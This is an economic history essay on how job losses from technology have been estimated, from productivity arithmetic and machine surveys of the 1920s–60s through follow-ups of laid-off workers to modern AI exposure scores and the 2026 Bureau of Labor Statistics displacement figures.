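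Output per man-hour also changes for reasons other than new machinery. Fabricant found that it rose sharply from 1920 to 1921 and from 1929 to 1931, when manufacturers were investing less, but barely rose in 1936–37, when they invested heavily. He suggested that factories took their worst equipment out of use when orders fell and brought it back when orders returned. The full-time week also fell from about 60 hours in 1899 to about 40 in 1937, and people on shorter weeks tend to work faster. A shorter week spreads the remaining work over more people, so displacement figures based on man-hours exaggerate the number of workers who lose their jobs.

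Ewan Clague, who had advised Hoover's committee, accepted that output was not fixed, but defended the calculation as a measure of the maximum risk. The productivity figure shows how many workers would lose their jobs if sales did not grow, which a union or a government might reasonably want to know. This defence works for a single factory with steady sales, but it is weaker for an industry, because sales can fall. The railways lost 71,000 jobs in the 1920s because they had less traffic, and if lorries had taken that traffic, technology eliminated more jobs than the supposed maximum. Newspapers and politicians also tended to leave out that the figure was a maximum.

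### Forty thousand jobs a week

The best-known number in the automation debate was 40,000 jobs destroyed every week, and its most widely quoted advocate was John Snyder, president of U.S. Industries. *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, a Detroit newspaper article (Robinson, 1965), reported that Snyder had no reliable figures to support it, and that the Secretary of Labor had none to support his own belief that automation made more jobs than it destroyed. The sociologist Daniel Bell told Robinson that "nobody knows a damn thing about it". Bell and Snyder had both just joined the new national commission on automation. Snyder served on it until his death in April 1965, according to the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy*.

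Snyder's figure of 40,000 lost jobs a week can be approximated from employment and productivity growth alone, without any data on layoffs, computers or automated factories. About 70 million Americans had jobs in the mid-1960s, and output per man-hour was growing by roughly 3 per cent a year. The formula gives 70 million × (1 − 1/1.03), which is 2.04 million jobs a year, or about 39,000 a week. Simply taking 3 per cent of 70 million gives 40,400 a week. Snyder may have reached his figure in another way. Output per man-hour had grown by 2 per cent a year between 1909 and 1947. At that rate the formula gives about 26,000 lost jobs a week for the same workforce, so most of the supposed losses would appear in any economy with moderate productivity growth.

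The government calculated its figures the same way. Leon Greenberg, who ran productivity statistics at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, explained the method in a statement printed in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). He said that with 60 million people employed in the private economy and productivity rising by 3 per cent, output had to grow enough to provide 1.8 million additional jobs a year, or unemployment would rise. This is correct as a statement about growth, but politicians treated the figure as a count of workers replaced by machines. Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, an edited lecture of May 1965 by the economist Yale Brozen, quotes the president as saying that machines replaced about 1.8 million jobholders every year.

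Brozen traced the error to the belief that buyers want a fixed amount of goods. Between 1919 and 1962 the man-hours needed per unit of output fell by 67 per cent, which on that belief should have eliminated two-thirds of the country's 42 million jobs. Instead, employment rose to 68 million. But Brozen also claimed that technical change had in effect created 20 million jobs in ten years, although total employment had grown by only 8 million. He got the figure by estimating how many more people employers would have hired if wages had risen much less than they did. Most of those 20 million jobs were therefore hypothetical, as were the jobs Snyder thought automation had destroyed.

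Greenberg also tried to improve on the formula by comparing 1957 with 1961 in 200 manufacturing industries. Output rose by 7.8 per cent, output per man-hour of production workers rose by 17.7 per cent, and the number of production workers fell by about 1.1 million. Some industries gained a total of 229,000 workers, and the others lost 1,323,000. Greenberg associated 576,000 of the losses with lower output and 747,000, or 187,000 a year, with higher productivity.

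The fixed-output formula, applied to the same figures, gives a displacement of nearly 2 million over the four years. Greenberg's total is much smaller because he began with industries in which employment had fallen, and so left out those where growing sales had offset the saving in labour. His method is a clear improvement, though he listed several reasons for caution. Part of a fall in employment can come from workers retiring or leaving for other jobs rather than from layoffs. Industry totals also leave out losses at one plant that are offset by gains at another. And productivity depends on the state of business, the skill of workers and the supply of materials as well as on technology, so he wrote "associated with" rather than "caused by".

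The choice of years also affects the result. The period from 1957 to 1961 was likely to show falling factory employment, because business was still strong for much of 1957 and two recessions followed. Robinson reported that manufacturers had added more than a million production workers in the three years to early 1965, although output per man-hour had risen faster since 1960 (3.6 per cent a year) than between 1947 and 1960 (3.1 per cent). By the formula, displacement had sped up while factory employment was growing. The Senate printed Greenberg's detailed figures in July 1964, but they stopped at 1961, and the decline they described had already reversed.

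Writers outside the Bureau soon dropped Greenberg's careful wording. Robinson, who wanted to calm fears about automation, cited the 187,000 as the yearly loss of factory jobs in 1950–60, but it was only the part of the loss associated with productivity, between 1957 and 1961. Commentary's *Automation and the State* attributed to the Bureau an estimate that technological advance had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. Greenberg and Clague, by then the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, had presented a paper in 1962 covering the same years. If the magazine's figure came from that paper, the magazine had also presented an association with productivity as a loss caused by technology.

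The same Senate hearings included a figure based on a survey of federal agencies. The Bureau of the Budget had asked them how many employees computers would displace in the 1965 fiscal year. They expected 4,141 out of about 2.25 million, and the budget director said that, with few exceptions, agencies would move these people to other jobs. At that rate, a workforce of 70 million would lose about 2,500 jobs a week to computers, about a sixteenth of Snyder's estimate. Government offices are a poor guide to car plants, and the agencies counted only computers. But unlike Snyder's estimate, this one started from a count of people whose work a machine was expected to take over.

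### The same arithmetic with AI

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity are often given as hours saved, which are even easier to convert into jobs. If AI saves a fraction s of working time, the same work needs only 1 − s as many people, so the calculated displacement is E × s, where E is employment. Suppose a survey finds that AI saves the average worker two hours in a 40-hour week, or 5 per cent, in a country with 160 million workers. The calculation then gives 8 million jobs. A headline could report that AI is about to destroy that many jobs, but the figure would be no more informative than Snyder's.

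The worker may use the two hours to check the AI system's output, do the job more thoroughly or go home earlier, and in none of these cases does an employer need fewer people. Fabricant knew his own data had a similar gap, because his output index reflected little of the improvement in factory goods between 1899 and 1937. If the worker does use the hours to produce more, the effect on jobs depends on sales, but the formula gives the same displacement whether or not sales grow. If AI halves the cost of advertising copy, small shops that never hired a copywriter may begin to buy it, and the trade could grow as the car industry did. If customers already buy all the copy they can use, copywriting will be more like one of Fabricant's mature industries, with output rising slowly while employment falls.

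Kaplan's carburettor example also has a modern counterpart. A company that lays off its translators and pays an AI supplier for translations will report higher output per employee. Some of that gain is labour that has moved to the supplier's engineers and data-centre staff, and the company's own accounts cannot show how much.

Economists who want to use productivity figures to study job loss from AI would do better to follow Greenberg by starting with industries where employment has fallen and estimating how much of the fall goes with lower sales and how much with higher output per worker. This would not show why output per worker rose. Output per worker also jumps when firms cut staff in a recession and then recover without rehiring, as American factories did in 1922, and an analyst who expects to find effects of AI could easily attribute the jump to it. Telling the two causes apart requires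 finding out which firms use AI and what work it does there.

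## Surveying what machines can do

Productivity figures do not show which machines saved the labour, so investigators in both debates also examined the machines themselves and asked how many people each could replace. A machine is easy to observe, and its manufacturer knows how fast it runs, but it is hard to work out from that speed how many people lost their jobs.

### The light-bulb machine

In 1932 a group of engineers and architects in New York, who called themselves Technocrats, began publicising a survey of American industry. Their leader, Howard Scott, wanted engineers to run the economy in place of businessmen and politicians. Time's *Technocrats* printed some of their findings, including that a new machine made 540 light bulbs a minute and replaced 10,000 men. They also claimed that 100 men could make all the bricks the country needed, and that 4,000 men with the best equipment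 could have planted the 1929 wheat crop, a job that would have taken six million with the methods of 1830. The claims spread quickly, and American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* puts the membership of Technocracy clubs in early 1933 at up to a quarter of a million.

The bulb machine shows how such claims mislead. A later article, Time's *Technocrat*, gave its speed as 442 bulbs a minute, 18 per cent slower, but still gave the number of men replaced as 10,000. The larger problem is that the claim compares the machine with hand work. William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor, told Congress in the hearings printed as *Unemployment in the United States* that one man had once needed a whole day to make 40 bulbs, and that a machine introduced the next year made 73,000 in 24 hours. If Green was right, a firm buying the newer machine would have replaced about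 nine older machines and their attendants. There were probably never 10,000 men to replace, since few customers would have bought so many bulbs at the price of hand work.

According to Jerome, all the improvements that lamp assembly plants made across the industry between 1920 and 1929 displaced either 14,787 or 22,931 workers, depending on which version of the fixed-output formula is used. The comparison is rough because these plants did only part of the work of making a bulb, but it makes the figure of 10,000 men for one machine look very unlikely.

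Some of the Technocrats' figures undermined their own argument. The Technocrats said that a ton of steel took 70 man-hours to make in 1900 and 13 in 1929. But they also said that the industry used 600 million man-hours to make 11 million tons in 1900, which is about 55 hours a ton. In 1929 it used 770 million man-hours to make 58 million tons. Steelmaking had become far more efficient, but it used more labour in total.

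Other lists of the time had similar faults. *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress* (Dankert, 1933) repeated examples then in circulation, such as seven men casting pig iron where 60 had worked before, and one man replacing 42 at open-hearth furnaces. Each example describes a single operation, so a reader cannot tell how many people worked in the rest of the plant, or how many plants had bought the equipment. The Technocrats also ignored the labour used to build the machines and supply them with fuel and materials, an objection raised by *Technocracy* (Hardcastle, 1933) in a British socialist newspaper. The article quoted their forecast that unemployment would rise from about 12 million to about 25 million by 1934, but unemployment began to fall in 1933.

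Technocracy lost its standing within months. *Denouement* (Jones, 2003), a set of university course notes, recounts how the editor of the trade magazine *Iron Age* checked the survey. Scott had claimed that output per worker in the iron industry had risen 650-fold, but the editor found a 23-fold rise over fifty years. Scott also credited a flour miller with producing 30,000 barrels a day, when the actual figure was 500. In January 1933 the American Engineering Council accused the Technocrats of using questionable data. Even correct figures would have been a poor guide to unemployment, because the Technocrats chose the most impressive machines and compared them with methods that industry had often abandoned long before.

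### Jerome's thousand plants

Harry Jerome's study for the National Bureau of Economic Research grew out of a fear of labour shortages. Congress had restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924, and employers wondered who would do the heavy, dirty work. Jerome set out to learn whether machines could do it. By the end of the decade people were worrying about a surplus of labour instead, so he turned to the effects of mechanization in general.

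He studied ordinary plants as well as advanced ones to avoid exaggerating "spectacular but unrepresentative developments." He chose industries for their differences rather than at random, including some that were growing and some shrinking, some highly mechanized and some mostly manual. Brickyards had simple processes and many unskilled workers. In foundries, machines were encroaching on skilled trades, and on the docks almost all the work was moving things. Most of the plants his staff visited were in the Northeast or around the Great Lakes. The mechanization survey covered 1,030 establishments with about 310,000 workers. Staff visited 710 of the establishments and surveyed the other 320 by mail.

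The investigators broke each industry into its main processes and asked executives how many people worked on each, how many of them ran machines and how many worked by hand. They then asked what labour-saving changes the plant had made since 1920 and how these had affected crew size, but they did not follow the workers who left.

The answers were very different from the Technocrats' lists. Hand workers made up 44 per cent of the workforce on the sites the staff inspected. Their share ranged from 12 per cent in cotton mills to about 70 per cent in iron and steel foundries and about 80 per cent in some industries outside manufacturing. In 45 brick plants, power equipment moved materials over less than half the distance they travelled. Few brickyards resembled the ideal plants in which one hundred men might have been able to make the nation's bricks.

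Jerome also studied how quickly machines spread, using records of 23 types of machine. A new type typically spent 3 to 11 years in commercial trials, then 4 to 11 years in rapid growth, then another 3 to 6 years in slower growth. Small plants kept using old equipment long after that. He took what he called a "middle-of-the-road" view that mechanization would continue at a moderate pace or faster, and that an uncontrollable surge was no more likely than a halt. He thought high wages and cheap borrowing had made mechanization unusually fast in the 1920s.

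Managers reported 356 changes that had together reduced the labour needed by 5,572 men. Nearly two-thirds of the changes saved fewer than ten men each, and Jerome concluded that a substantial part of the reduction in labour came from gradually "nibbling away" at crews. But in his own table these small changes account for only 928 of the 5,572 men, about a sixth, which supports his conclusion less than he suggests.

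The total of 5,572 counts only actual reductions in crews. Adding Jerome's "constructive" displacement raises it to about 8,633. Almost half of the larger figure comes from 69 plants that Jerome's staff surveyed by post in 1928. Each plant reported only the change that saved the most labour, so the postal survey selected for striking cases, though less severely than the Technocrats had.

Employment in an occupation can rise even while machines are saving labour in it. The Bell telephone system installed automatic dialling in the 1920s, and by 1930 it would have needed 69,421 more operators to handle its calls at the 1921 rate of work. Over the same years the number of operators it employed rose from 118,470 to 143,979. The women who might otherwise have been hired for those 69,421 jobs could not have known that they had missed out.

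The survey also missed some of the labour that plants saved. In the plants that Jerome's staff inspected, mostly in 1925, the reported savings came to 4.6 per cent of the workforce, but Weintraub's productivity figures imply that greater efficiency had displaced more than a fifth of factory workers between 1921 and 1925. Jerome warned against relying on his percentage because some managers had not reported every change. Much of the gap is probably also due to gains that did not come from machines, such as better management, the closing of inefficient plants and the recovery of output after the slump of 1921.

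### From a machine to an industry

Jerome's most useful calculation for monitoring job loss from AI is his estimate of the labour that could still be saved by machines most firms had not yet bought. Some cotton mills had installed a fast new combination of machines for winding thread and preparing it for the loom. About 7 per cent of the workers in the mills he surveyed did this work, and he estimated that the new machines halved the labour needed. He assumed that a fifth of mills already had the machines or could not use them. That left a possible saving of 7 per cent × 50 per cent × 80 per cent, or 2.8 per cent of the workforce, about 12,500 people.

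An estimate of this kind requires three numbers: how many people do the work, how much of their labour the machine saves, and how many workplaces could use it. Jerome called his own attempts tentative. The third number was often the hardest to find. "Technical progress far outruns actual practice", he wrote in his chapter on the pace of mechanization. Cotton mill executives told him they still used many non-automatic looms, because scrapping them before they wore out would mean paying for new ones. Some old foundries had roofs too low for overhead conveyors. The manager of a summer hotel open nine weeks a year bought few machines because he would have had to pay for them all year.

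Before Jerome published, Ewan Clague had criticised surveys of single industries. In the memorandum that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) printed, he objected that they went out of date quickly and that later surveys could not easily be linked to them. They also missed employment gains in other industries. Jerome's book dated quickly too, because he did most of his fieldwork in 1925, nine years before it appeared. He listed picking strawberries, thinning sugar beet and reading addresses in the post office among the jobs that machines could not do, but machines have now read addresses to sort mail for decades.

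In 1964, when Clague was its head, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a review of technology in 36 major industries. For each industry, the staff described the main innovations, judged how far they would spread in the next five to ten years, and discussed the likely effect on jobs. Covering so many industries at once partly met his objection about gains elsewhere. But the staff did not estimate how many people automation would put out of work in total, and the evidence would not have supported such an estimate.

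The bureau then prepared projections of employment from 1964 to 1975 for the national commission on automation. It expected total employment to grow from about 70 million to 88.7 million and the number of less-skilled jobs to stay roughly steady, which calmed fears that machines would soon leave unskilled workers without jobs. However, the bureau had assumed an unemployment rate of 3 per cent in 1975, so its projections could not show whether automation would cause mass unemployment.

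Unemployment actually averaged 8.5 per cent in 1975, and about 86 million people had jobs. Part of the shortfall arose because the projection included workers aged 14 and 15, whom the official count dropped in 1967. The occupational figures are more informative, though changes in classification make the comparison approximate. The bureau had expected clerical workers to increase from 10.7 million to 14.6 million, and they reached about 15 million even though offices had installed thousands of computers. It had expected operatives, mostly semi-skilled machine workers, to increase from 12.9 million to 14.8 million, but there were still only about 13 million.

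Factories employed about 20 million people in 1973 and only about 18 million in 1975, after a severe recession, so much of the shortfall in operatives was probably cyclical rather than caused by automation. The projection had been fairly accurate about the general direction of employment. But its errors could come from technology, the business cycle or its assumptions, so it could not show how much technology had contributed.

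### How an AI exposure score works

Economists now survey what AI can do using exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Most researchers start with O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks, abilities and activities of each occupation. They rate each item's exposure to AI and combine the ratings into a score for the occupation.

The most widely used ratings come from Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock's *GPTs are GPTs*, which they based on the language models of 2023. People and an AI model judged whether a language model could at least halve the time that a task takes. Some tasks qualified with a language model alone, and others only with additional software built around one. Suppose a copywriter has five tasks:

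| Task | Hours a week | Could AI halve the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting advertisements | 8 | Yes |
| Proofreading | 2 | Yes |
| Researching competitors | 6 | Only with added software |
| Meeting clients | 20 | No |
| Approving final layouts | 4 | No |

Without weighting by hours, the score is 40 per cent if only the first two tasks count, 50 per cent if the third counts as half a task, and 60 per cent if it counts in full. All three scoring methods are in use. Weighting the tasks by hours lowers the 40 per cent score to 25 per cent and the 60 per cent score to 40 per cent, because the copywriter spends half the week in meetings.

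None of these numbers is the share of copywriters who will lose their jobs. If AI exactly halved the time for all three exposed tasks, it would save eight hours a week, or 20 per cent. Under the fixed-output formula, an agency with 100 copywriters and no new business would then lose 20 jobs. An occupation with a score of 60 per cent would therefore lose a fifth of its jobs if every agency bought the extra software and sold no more advertising than before.

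The result also depends on who does the rating. *AI & Jobs*, the campaign group TechEquity's review of 28 widely cited studies, found 13 that reported or predicted significant displacement. More than half of these relied on an AI model to judge what AI could do. TechEquity also objects that the method treats a job as a list of separate tasks. But tasks depend on one another. If the copywriter's drafts wait a week for a client's approval, faster drafting may not let the agency take on more work or employ fewer people.

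### The 2026 exposure categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics added exposure categories to its employment projections. The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains how it combined five sources. Three are theoretical. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities jobs require. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks as described above, and Eisfeldt and colleagues had a different AI model apply the same scheme. The other two draw on records of how people used Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

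The staff ranked every occupation within each source and converted the ranks to percentiles. They then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. For 75 occupations, they estimated scores missing from at least one source. According to TechInformed, 206 occupations, about a quarter, fell into the "very high" group.

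Because the categories rest on ranks, a "very high" rating means that an occupation ranks high compared with others, not that AI can do most of the job. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, the ranks would not change, so the categories cannot show whether the threat to jobs as a whole is growing. The medians also hide disagreement among the sources. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.20, 0.55 and 0.90 gets the same median as one with ranks of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.56, though the sources disagree much more about the first.

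Three of the five sources also depend on the same ideas about which tasks AI can help with. Eisfeldt and colleagues borrowed their scheme from Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic counts a use of Claude only if the Eloundou ratings class the task as one that AI could speed up. If those ideas are wrong about an occupation, all three sources may well be wrong about it.

### Where the scores disagree

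Differences in definition alone can produce very different results. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model by itself could greatly speed up about 15 per cent of all tasks in the American economy. When they included software built on such models, the figure rose to between 47 and 56 per cent.

Scores from different years can disagree about which occupations are exposed. In a study first circulated in 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each occupation. They thought creative work would be hard to automate and gave writers and authors a probability of about 4 per cent. Microsoft's researchers, using Copilot conversations from 2024, placed writers and authors among the occupations to which AI was most applicable. Broady, in slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared the two by matching Frey and Osborne's scores to 73 of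 the 80 occupations that Microsoft's researchers had identified. Both sets of researchers may have judged the technology of their time correctly, but the technology changed. Clague's complaint that surveys go out of date quickly applies to scores as well.

Usage data record tasks that people have already given AI, so researchers do not have to guess what it can do. They tend to show less use than the theoretical scores would allow. When Handa and colleagues at Anthropic matched Claude conversations to O*NET tasks early in 2025, they found use in at least a quarter of the tasks for about 36 per cent of occupations, and in at least three-quarters for only about 4 per cent. Some of this gap must come from the delay that Jerome observed between invention and use. Some may arise because workers used another company's product, or because a large share of Claude's users were programmers.

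The companies' usage data do not track jobs either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that these measures link a conversation to a task but do not record whether the user works in an occupation that does that task. A request to draft a lease might come from a lawyer, a lawyer's secretary or a landlord who would otherwise have paid a lawyer. All three would add to the recorded exposure of legal work, but only the landlord's request takes business away from lawyers, and it cannot be reliably identified from the chat log.

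### A ceiling that moves

Exposure is best understood as an upper limit on direct displacement. AI cannot take over a task it cannot do, so the share of an occupation's work that AI removes should not exceed the share exposed to it. Jerome's other two numbers lower the estimate, because AI saves only part of the labour on many tasks and some workplaces will not adopt it. Growing sales reduce job losses further. Actual losses can be far below the limit, as they were for the dial telephone.

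The five theoretical sources behind the 2026 categories assume the AI of mid-2023 or earlier, and most leave out image and video generation. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the true ceiling is higher for many occupations, as it turned out to be for the post office workers whom Jerome thought safe. The ceiling also excludes indirect losses, such as those of railwaymen whose freight moved to lorries. Similarly, if people ask a chatbot instead of visiting a website, the staff who sell the website's advertising may lose their jobs even though AI does none of their work.

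Even an up-to-date score cannot show whether AI will replace workers or assist them. Eloundou's raters asked whether AI could halve the time a task takes, and a yes could mean half as many workers or twice as much work from the same number. Jerome pointed out that a "labour-saving" device may save only effort. A machine that fed coal into locomotives let the fireman shovel less, but the railway still needed him and an engineer on the engine.

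Anthropic tries to separate automation from augmentation by studying how people use Claude. Handa and colleagues classed 43 per cent of conversations as automation, in which the user hands over the task, and 57 per cent as augmentation, in which the user works on the task with Claude. Anthropic's newer measure gives more weight to tasks with a higher share of automation. This is an improvement, but it still measures how people use Claude, not what employers decide. An accountant who hands a whole report to Claude may keep her job and spend the time with clients, while two accountants who each work closely with it may become so productive that their firm needs only one.

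The bureau states that its categories do not distinguish automation from augmentation or estimate how many workers AI will replace. TechInformed points out that customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure, but the bureau expects employment by 2035 to fall by 5 per cent for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4 per cent for web developers.

These projections cannot provide an independent test of the scores. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS approach to generative AI's impact on employment projections* explains that staff used the scores of Felten and colleagues, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations to study for effects of AI. If the exposed occupations turn out to have worse projections, one reason may be that staff looked for job losses there. Like the projections for 1964–75, these are also conditional.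 The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) has total employment rising from 170.3 million to 176.2 million by 2035, and its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says that the method assumes technology will advance much as it has in the past. Staff depart from this assumption only where they find convincing evidence, so if AI displaces workers much faster than earlier machines did, the projections will probably understate the losses at first.

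## Following workers after a layoff

Exposure scores estimate how much of a job AI could do, but they don't measure what happens to people who lose their jobs. In the 1931 memorandum that the Bureau of Labor Statistics printed, Ewan Clague argued that the most direct way to find out was probably to start from a known layoff, identify the workers and trace them. The researcher establishes why the jobs ended before interviewing anyone, so the interviews can focus on how the workers fared.

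### How long is the long run?

Tracing workers could also show how long the "long run" in Paul Douglas's argument about absorption lasted. Clague's reply to Douglas amounts to a formula:

Number unemployed at any time = workers displaced per year × average time out of work, in years

If 200,000 workers are displaced each year and each is out of work for six months, the formula gives 200,000 × 0.5 = 100,000 unemployed at any time. About 16,700 people lose their jobs every month. From the sixth month on, each new group loses its jobs just as an earlier group finds work, so six groups of about 16,700 are always unemployed.

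The spells can differ in length. Suppose half of the 200,000 are out of work for two months and the other half for ten. The average is still six months and the total unemployed on any given day is still 100,000, but about 83,000 of them are in ten-month spells. A researcher who interviewed people at an employment office would meet mostly workers with long spells, and would overestimate how long a typical displaced worker stays unemployed. Tracing everyone from the same layoff avoids this error.

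The formula also shows that technological unemployment can rise even if no firm buys a new machine. If a slump doubles the time it takes to find work, the number of technologically unemployed workers doubles too.

Multiplying the number of workers displaced each year by the time they spent unemployed gives a rough idea of scale for the 1920s. Weintraub estimated that efficiency displaced 2,832,000 factory workers in nine years, or about 315,000 a year. If each was unemployed for six months, about 157,000 would have been unemployed at any time, or 6 per cent of the jobless whom the census counted in Class A in April 1930. Both inputs are weak, because Weintraub calculated displacement from productivity figures and Clague used six months only as an illustration. The follow-up studies were meant to find out how long workers stayed unemployed.

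### Three studies from the 1920s

Clague knew of three studies that had started from specific layoffs. Isador Lubin, of the Institute of Economics in Washington, studied 750 workers from many industries whom employers in Baltimore, Worcester and Chicago had laid off because of technical improvements. Lubin reported that almost half were still without work when interviewed. According to a trade union statement in *Unemployment in the United States*, fewer than a tenth of those who found work went back to their old jobs, about a third stayed in the same industry, and 54 per cent changed to a completely different kind of work, often at lower pay.

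Robert Myers, of the University of Chicago, followed more than 500 skilled cutters who lost their jobs in the city's clothing industry between 1922 and 1926. Studying one trade made the workers easy to compare, but their experience is a poor guide to that of labourers. Some of the cutters also received a dismissal wage, an early form of severance pay, which may have allowed them to search longer for work.

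Clague, with Walter Couper at Yale, studied about 1,200 rubber workers who lost their jobs when two Connecticut factories closed in 1929. Closures are useful to study because the employer does not pick out the least adaptable workers for dismissal. Clague and Couper covered the entire workforces, women as well as men, and collected information on the workers' families. But these workers were looking for jobs as the Depression began, so the time they spent unemployed would have been a poor estimate for a normal year.

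The two factories also show how much the results depend on the share of workers located. The researchers located 92 per cent of the workers in New Haven but only about half in Hartford. If 60 per cent of those located in each city had found jobs, the share of all workers with jobs in New Haven would lie between 55 per cent, if none of the missing had work, and 63 per cent, if all of them did. In Hartford it would lie between 30 and 80 per cent. Clague thought many of the Hartford results were open to doubt because the missing workers might have fared quite differently from the rest.

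### Manchester after the mills closed

A much larger closure followed in September 1935, when the Amoskeag Manufacturing Company shut its textile mills in Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 75,000. The company had employed as many as 11,000 people there in its busiest week that year. *Labor and the Shut-Down of the Amoskeag Textile Mills* (Creamer and Coulter, 1939), a study for the relief agency's National Research Project, investigated the consequences.

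Interviewers looked for a sample of the workers late in 1936, about a year after the closure, and failed to find almost a quarter of them. Of those they interviewed, two-fifths of the men and one-fifth of the women had done any work since losing their jobs at the mills. If a quarter of the men were missing, the share of all the men who had worked was between 30 per cent, if none of the missing men had, and 55 per cent, if all of them had. Creamer and Coulter believed that most of the missing had left the city and that some had probably found jobs, so the true figure was probably above 30 per cent. The missing men make the result less exact, but even at the upper limit, nearly half of the men had gone a year without any job.

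Laid-off workers in Manchester were slow to find new work because private employers were hiring few people. Between April 1935 and October 1936 the state employment office placed only 544 people in private jobs. In 1938 almost 29 per cent of the city's families were still receiving relief or working on relief projects.

The cause of the closure is much harder to establish than its effects. Since 1921 the company had lost money more often than it made a profit. Creamer and Coulter considered old machinery, excess capacity in the industry, competition from other fabrics, changes in fashion, speculation in raw materials, faulty accounting and local taxes. New England had about 80 per cent of the country's cotton spindles in 1880 and less than 30 per cent in 1935, as production moved south. Some of the Manchester workers had probably lost their jobs to better machines in other companies' mills,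 but researchers could not find out how many by interviewing them.

### The plants of the early 1960s

Clague was Commissioner of Labor Statistics when the Bureau of Labor Statistics took up the method during the automation debate. Its *Case Studies of Displaced Workers* (1964) covered nearly 3,000 workers who had lost jobs between 1960 and 1962 at an oil refinery, an automotive equipment plant, a glass jar plant, a floor covering plant and two small foundries, which the staff treated as one case.

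The staff took names and addresses from company records and posted questionnaires to the workers. At the two largest sites they drew a sample, and in the other three cases they obtained information on more than 90 per cent of the workers. More than half answered the first letter, and about half of the rest answered a reminder. The staff then telephoned or visited some of those who had not replied, and gave their answers extra weight to represent the others. The people reached this way were more bitter towards their old employer or union than those who had replied by post, but their employment status was not significantly different. So in these plants, at least, the postal replies alone would have given a fairly accurate picture of employment.

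Two-thirds of the workers had jobs at the time of the surveys. Nearly a quarter were looking for work, and the remaining tenth had retired or stopped looking. In five of the six areas, their unemployment rate was more than five times the local rate. In four of the five cases, more than half had been out of work for at least 16 weeks. In every case, most of those who had found jobs earned less per hour than before, and at least a quarter had taken a cut of 20 per cent or more. In the two cases with enough women to compare, the unemployment rate for women was almost three times the rate for men.

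These results do not quite measure how long the workers took to find jobs, because many were still unemployed when they were surveyed, 6 to 21 months after the layoffs. A new job did not always end the problem either. One former foundry worker wrote that he was about to lose his next job "because of automation". Clague's formula would count him twice, once for each layoff.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics looked for layoffs due solely to technological change and reported that they were "difficult to find", a difficulty Clague had predicted in 1931. Technology played a part in all five cases, but so did the loss of an important customer, consumers switching to a product made from another material, or a history of labour disputes.

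The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Weathering Layoffs in a Small Community* (1966) reports two further studies, one of workers laid off from 13 potteries around East Liverpool, Ohio, and one of workers laid off from a carpet mill in the Northeast. The bureau sponsored them to learn what happens to workers when imports take their employers' business. Neither study found conclusive evidence that imports were a major cause of the layoffs, and both found other causes. Imports had seemed a plausible cause at the mill, because carpet imports rose after a tariff cut and the mill's shipments then fell by more than 35 per cent in two years. Researchers could not confirm the effect of imports even though customs officers count them, so they had little chance of isolating the effect of a competitor's looms.

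Arnold Tolles, a Cornell economist, ran the carpet mill study. He selected 160 of 794 laid-off workers for interviews 10 to 34 months after they lost their jobs. On average, they had spent 19 months in the labour force since the layoff and had been unemployed for nine of those months. One in eight had found no work. The final average must have been higher than nine months, because a quarter of those still in the labour force were unemployed in April 1963. Even with a nine-month average, displacing 200,000 workers a year would mean 150,000 unemployed at any time.

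Tolles's study also shows that comparing wages in old and new jobs can understate workers' losses. Average wages in the new jobs were 7 per cent lower than at the mill. But when Tolles averaged the reemployed workers' earnings over the whole period since the layoff, including the weeks without work, their weekly income was no more than 75 per cent of its level in their last year at the mill.

The mill was not typical. Local unemployment never fell below 7 per cent in the three years before the interviews, and more than three-quarters of the workers were unwilling to take a job beyond commuting distance. The sample came from the company's list of workers with first claim on any vacancy, which left out people the mill had already rehired. That made sense for a study of permanent job loss, but it excluded many of the shortest spells out of work.

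### Why the cases did not add up

Clague had foreseen most of these weaknesses. Tracing workers took so much time and money that researchers could make only occasional surveys. Studying only layoffs with a clear technological cause kept the number of workers small, and researchers were more likely to choose unusual cases because those were more interesting. He still wanted universities and city groups to run many small local studies, which he thought would need little central coordination.

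Researchers carried out many studies of laid-off workers, but the results could not be combined. Gordus, Jarley and Ferman (1981), in *Plant Closings and Economic Dislocation*, reviewed 20 studies of 27 closings from the previous two decades and found that the researchers had used different methods and often asked different questions. The three also pointed out that nobody knew how many plants closed in a year, why they closed or how many workers lost their jobs. The studies estimated time out of work for particular towns, but Clague's formula also needs the number of people displaced each year, which a set of selected cases cannot provide.

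### The Displaced Workers Supplement

The United States has collected national figures on displaced workers since 1984. Every two years, in January, interviewers for the Current Population Survey ask everyone aged 20 or over whether they lost or left a job in the previous three calendar years because their plant or company closed or moved, their position or shift was abolished, there was not enough work, or something similar happened. People who give one of the three named reasons count as displaced, whether or not technology caused the job loss.

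The latest results are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), published in August, and can be compared with those in its *Worker Displacement* (2024). Except for the count of short-tenured workers, the figures below refer to long-tenured workers, who had been with their employer for at least three years.

| | January 2024 survey | January 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Period of job loss | 2021–23 | 2023–25 |
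| Long-tenured workers displaced | 2.6 million | 3.3 million |
| Short-tenured workers displaced | 3.7 million | 4.1 million |
| Employed at the survey | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Unemployed at the survey | 16.1% | 18.3% |
| Outside the labour force | 18.2% | 15.7% |
| Lost the job because the position or shift was abolished | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| Earning as much as before or more | 62% | 49% |

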